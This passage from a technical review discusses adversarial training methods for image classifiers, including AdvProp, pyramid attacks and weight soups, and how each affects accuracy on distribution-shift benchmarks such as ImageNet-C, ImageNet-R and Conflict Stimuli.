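The comparison with Gaussian noise suggests that the range of perturbation sizes used in training also matters. Noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on $d$ values almost always has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which is about 2.8 for $\sigma = 0.05$ on CIFAR-10. A network trained only on noisy images is therefore trained on changes of nearly the same size. Its loss was lowest for noise close to that size and higher for weaker and stronger noise. Adversarial training searches the whole ball for the worst change, so it also covers smaller ones. Training with Gaussian noise helped a lot against noise corruptions but worsened average performance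 on digital and weather corruptions, whereas $l_2$ training helped with all four groups of corruptions.

All these methods lowered accuracy on fog and low contrast. Both corruptions change large areas of the image together, often by a lot, and a pixel attack with a small budget can't reproduce that.

### Separate weights for clean images

AdvProp limits the loss of clean accuracy with its two sets of batch normalization layers, the main set for clean images and the auxiliary set for attacked ones. For each batch, as Xie, Tan and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), it

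1. attacks the network with the auxiliary layers switched in;
2. runs the clean images through the main layers and the attacked images through the auxiliary layers;
3. adds the two losses and updates the weights, most of which both kinds of image share.

AdvProp discards the auxiliary layers after training. With EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2% and ImageNet-A accuracy from 37.7% to 44.7%. On Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the textures of photographs, accuracy rose from 21.8% to 26.6%. On ImageNet-C, the mean corruption error (mCE), which measures errors relative to those of an older network, fell from 59.4 to 52.9.

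Network size and attack strength both affect the results. The smallest network in the family, B0, gained only 0.4 points on ImageNet-A. Its ImageNet accuracy was 77.6% when the attack could change each pixel value by one brightness step, and 77.1% when the limit was four steps. B7 did slightly better with the stronger attack.

Training on a mix of clean and attacked images worked less well without separate layers for each. B7 reached 85.1% on ImageNet but only 40.4% on ImageNet-A. Mixing without them lowered ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4.

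An earlier experiment by Xie's team is closer to what happens in a soup. They trained networks on attacked images for 175 epochs and then on clean images for the rest of the run. B7 reached 84.8%, slightly higher than with ordinary training, but the smaller B3 scored 0.2 points lower than with ordinary training. The nominal copy in the ImageNet soups similarly started as $\theta_\infty$ and then had 100 epochs of clean training. It may have kept something useful from its robust start, so it isn't equivalent to an ordinary network.

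All this takes extra compute. When *Fast AdvProp* (2022) gave AdvProp only as much compute as ordinary training, the five-step attack left enough for just 15 epochs, and accuracy fell to 66.8%.

### Attacks at several scales

Vision transformers have no batch normalization, so Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, changed the attack instead. Their perturbation is a sum over scales:

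$$x_{\text{adv}} = \mathrm{clip}\Big(x + \sum_{s \in \{32,\,16,\,1\}} m_s\, \delta_s\Big), \qquad \|\delta_s\|_\infty \le \tfrac{6}{255}, \qquad m_{32} = 20,\; m_{16} = 10,\; m_1 = 1.$$

At scale $s$, all pixels in an $s \times s$ square share one change per colour channel. The attack can brighten or darken a 32 × 32 square by up to 120 of the 255 steps, a 16 × 16 square by a further 60, and any single pixel by only six more. The large changes are coarse and leave the object recognisable.

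The table gives results for ViT-B16. Higher is better in every column except mCE, the second shift column from the left, where lower is better.

| Training | ImageNet | A | C (mCE) | R | Sketch | Stylized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 79.92% | 17.48% | 52.46 | 38.24% | 29.08% | 11.02% |
| With random pyramid noise | 80.06% | 19.15% | 52.49 | 39.78% | 30.30% | 11.64% |
| With pixel attack | 80.42% | 19.15% | 47.68 | 45.39% | 34.40% | 18.28% |
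| With pyramid attack | 81.71% | 22.99% | 44.99 | 47.66% | 36.77% | 19.14% |
| Pyramid attack, unmatched Dropout | 79.43% | 14.13% | 54.70 | 52.34% | 40.25% | 22.34% |

Random noise with the same pyramid structure did little, so most of the gain comes from optimising the perturbation, but it may not need to be optimised for each image. In *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) report that the Pyramid method takes up to seven times as much computation as ordinary training, and they reduce this by learning one pattern for the whole dataset. In one comparison, the shared pattern added 1.97 points on ImageNet, while a one-step Pyramid attack on each image added 0.62.

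The last row of the table is the most informative for soups. Dropout switches off random units during training. Clean and attacked images use the same random units in the other attack rows, but in the last row clean images train random parts of the network while attacked images train all of it. Herrmann and colleagues argue that this fits the full network, which is used in testing, more closely to attacked images. Accuracy then falls on ImageNet, A and C but rises on R, Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet. A pixel attack had a similar effect on MLP-Mixer, a different kind of network, which lost about a point on both ImageNet and A but gained 5.9 points on R and 4.7 on Sketch.

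The test sets seem to fall into two groups. On ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet, moving the soup further towards weights trained on attacked images keeps improving accuracy after accuracy on ordinary photographs has started to fall.

### From texture to shape

Texture is missing or misleading in all the sets in the first group. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that adversarially trained networks depend less on texture. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) measured this dependence for three architectures, comparing standard networks with ones trained against $l_2$ attacks with a budget of 3.

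They used the Conflict Stimuli, leaving out the 80 of 1,280 images whose shape and texture belonged to the same class. Counting only images where a network chose the shape's class or the texture's, the standard networks chose shape 25% of the time on average and the robust ones 67%.

They then took photographs that both versions of a network classified correctly and altered them. For ResNet-50, the results were:

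| Altered images | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Patches scrambled (shape destroyed) | 58.0% | 34.5% |
| Textures replaced | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| Black and white | 17.0% | 53.9% |
| Silhouettes | 4.0% | 22.3% |
| ImageNet-C | 56.9% | 48.8% |

The robust network does better than the standard one when texture is removed, but worse when shape is removed. It also does worse on ImageNet-C, even though Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained to rely on shape were more resistant to many distortions. Relying on shape is therefore not enough to make a network resist corruptions. Chen and colleagues say that none of their robust networks improved on ImageNet-C, but in their own figures AlexNet, the oldest of the three, improves from 35.1% to 44.9%. They also used a large $l_2$ budget, and Kireev's results suggest that a smaller one might have worked better.

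A preference for shape in the output doesn't mean the network has units that detect shapes. Chen's team found that individual units in the robust networks mostly responded to simple patterns such as colours and textures, and favoured neither shape nor texture strongly. The first layer's filters were smoother and blocked pixel noise. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) makes a related distinction between the shape information a network represents and how much that information affects its decisions.

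### What the best soups contain

Croce and colleagues found the same division between test sets when they searched over soups of four ingredients. In the five best soups for ImageNet, ImageNet-ReaL, V2, A and C, the nominal copy dominates, with a weight of 0.8 or 1, though some robust copy always contributes. For R, Sketch and Conflict Stimuli, $\theta_\infty$ matters most. On Conflict Stimuli, every top soup gives the nominal copy a weight of −0.4. Rebuffi and colleagues' results with token soups partly match this division. R and Sketch did best with a mixture of the clean and adversarial tokens, but so did C, and about half the test sets did best with the clean token alone.

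The mixing weights are easy to misread as shares of a recipe. Because they sum to one and every copy started from $\theta_\infty$, the soup is

$$\theta^w = \theta_\infty + w_2\, d_2 + w_3\, d_1 + w_4\, d_{\text{nominal}}, \qquad d_q = \theta_{\infty \to q} - \theta_\infty.$$

The weight on $\theta_\infty$ no longer appears because the other three weights determine it. A large weight on $\theta_\infty$ means that, on balance, the search added little of the fine-tuning changes, or even subtracted some. A nominal weight of 1 doesn't remove the robust network, since $d_{\text{nominal}}$ is a change made to it.

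Ingredients with equal weights can also differ in how much they influence the soup. The nominal copy had 100 epochs of fine-tuning and may have moved much further than the others. If $d_{\text{nominal}}$ were five times as long as $d_1$, a weight of 0.2 on the nominal copy would move the soup as far as a weight of 1 on the $l_1$ copy. To find out how much an ingredient matters, one would have to change its weight and measure the loss of accuracy.

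Croce and colleagues suggest that the weight of −0.4 reduces the nominal copy's bias towards texture and strengthens the attention to shape that robust networks already have. This fits the results of Chen's team and is probably at least part of the explanation. But subtracting $d_{\text{nominal}}$ undoes every change that clean fine-tuning made to the network. Those changes may include greater use of colour, and an image's colour also changes when it takes on another object's texture. The subtraction might also simply make the network more robust, as extrapolation sometimes did under $l_\infty$ attack.

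Accuracy on Conflict Stimuli can't distinguish between these explanations. An image counts as correct only if the network names the shape, so the soup could have gained its 7.6 points over $\theta_\infty$ by naming the texture less often or by making fewer unrelated errors. Counting shape, texture and other answers separately would show which happened. Scrambled images and silhouettes would provide a further test. If the soup relies more on shape than $\theta_\infty$ does, it should do worse on scrambled images and better on silhouettes.

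### Severity and the type of corruption

On ImageNet-C, the best mixture changes with the severity of the corruption. As pixelation or JPEG compression gets worse, the nominal network's share of the mixture falls and a robust network's share rises. The robust network is the $l_1$ copy for pixelation and $\theta_\infty$ for JPEG. This makes sense if choosing a mixture works like choosing a budget in Kireev's experiments, where too much robust training lowers clean accuracy. A mildly corrupted image is still close to an ordinary photograph, so a network tuned to photographs does well on it.

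Croce and colleagues also suggest that different corruptions may resemble the geometry of different $l_p$ balls. One could check this by measuring how evenly a corruption $\delta$ spreads its change over the $d$ values of an image:

$$s(\delta) = \frac{\|\delta\|_1}{d\,\|\delta\|_\infty}.$$

This equals 1 if every value changes by the same amount and $1/d$ if only one value changes. Pixelation leaves flat areas almost untouched and changes edges a lot, so $s$ should be low, as in a typical $l_1$ attack. JPEG compression spreads small errors over whole blocks, which is more like an $l_\infty$ attack. If the suggestion is right, $s$ should predict which robust copy gets the weight across all 15 corruption types.

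Even then, the match would be only approximate. Training a ResNet-50 to resist $l_2$ attacks worked much better than training it to resist $l_\infty$ attacks against the adversarial version of JPEG that Kaufmann and colleagues tested. The best norm to train for may therefore depend on whether an attacker controls the corruption.

### Can one soup resist attacks and natural shifts?

Good accuracy under natural shift is weak evidence of robustness to attacks. In clean mode, the network of Rebuffi and colleagues with separate classification tokens was more accurate than a nominal one, but its robust accuracy was about 0%. Robust accuracy was also practically zero with separate normalization scales and offsets, the closest equivalent to AdvProp in a transformer. Herrmann and colleagues state that adversarial robustness was not a concern of their work or of AdvProp.

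The token soup with the best average over the eight test sets has $\beta = 0.9$, which is close to clean mode because the adversarial token contributes only a tenth. If robust accuracy fell linearly from 52.19% in robust mode to zero in clean mode, this soup would have about 5%, but the actual figure could be higher or lower.

The four-ingredient soup with the best average is harder to judge. Its weights on the nominal copy and $\theta_\infty$ are positive and similar, so it might keep useful robustness. But its clean accuracy is 82.49%, almost the same as a nominal network's and 5.6 points above that of $\theta_\infty$, which suggests that it has lost much of its robustness. The soup for Conflict Stimuli has a negative nominal weight, so it is more likely to resist attacks, but it may do badly on ordinary photographs.

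Some networks have been tested on both attacks and natural shifts. The starting network $\theta_\infty$ has 56.19% robust accuracy against $l_\infty$ attacks and averages 56.09% on the eight sets, four points below AdvProp. Joint training with MAX protects against attacks in several norms but averages only 51.36% on the same sets. A soup would be useful if it kept most of MAX's union accuracy and stayed close to AdvProp's accuracy on the shifted sets.

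The missing measurement is the union accuracy of the soup that performs best on average across the shifts. Measuring it requires attacking that soup's weights in $l_\infty$, $l_2$ and $l_1$, at the budgets used in the other ImageNet experiments. With 5,000 images and 40 steps per norm, this takes 600,000 gradient computations, about half as many as one epoch of ordinary ImageNet training.

If that soup turns out to have little robustness, another one on the grid might still do both. The search should then look for

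$$\max_{w}\; \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8} A_k(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(w) \ge u,$$

where $A_k(w)$ is the soup's accuracy on test set $k$, $U(w)$ its union accuracy and $u$ the lowest union accuracy the user will accept. Repeating this for several values of $u$ would give the whole trade-off. A first pass could attack all 460 soups with $l_\infty$ only, on 1,000 images each, which takes about as many gradient computations as 14 epochs of training. Soups that fail this test can't have good union accuracy, so only the rest need the other two attacks.

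The average favours nominal weights because they dominate on five of the eight sets. Someone who expects mainly drawings and cartoons could count R and Sketch more heavily, and the conflict with robustness may then be much smaller.

A network that resists attacks on photographs and recognises untouched sketches may still fail when an attacker alters the sketches. The soup chosen for Sketch classifies 40.73% of untouched sketches correctly, so its accuracy on attacked sketches can't exceed that.
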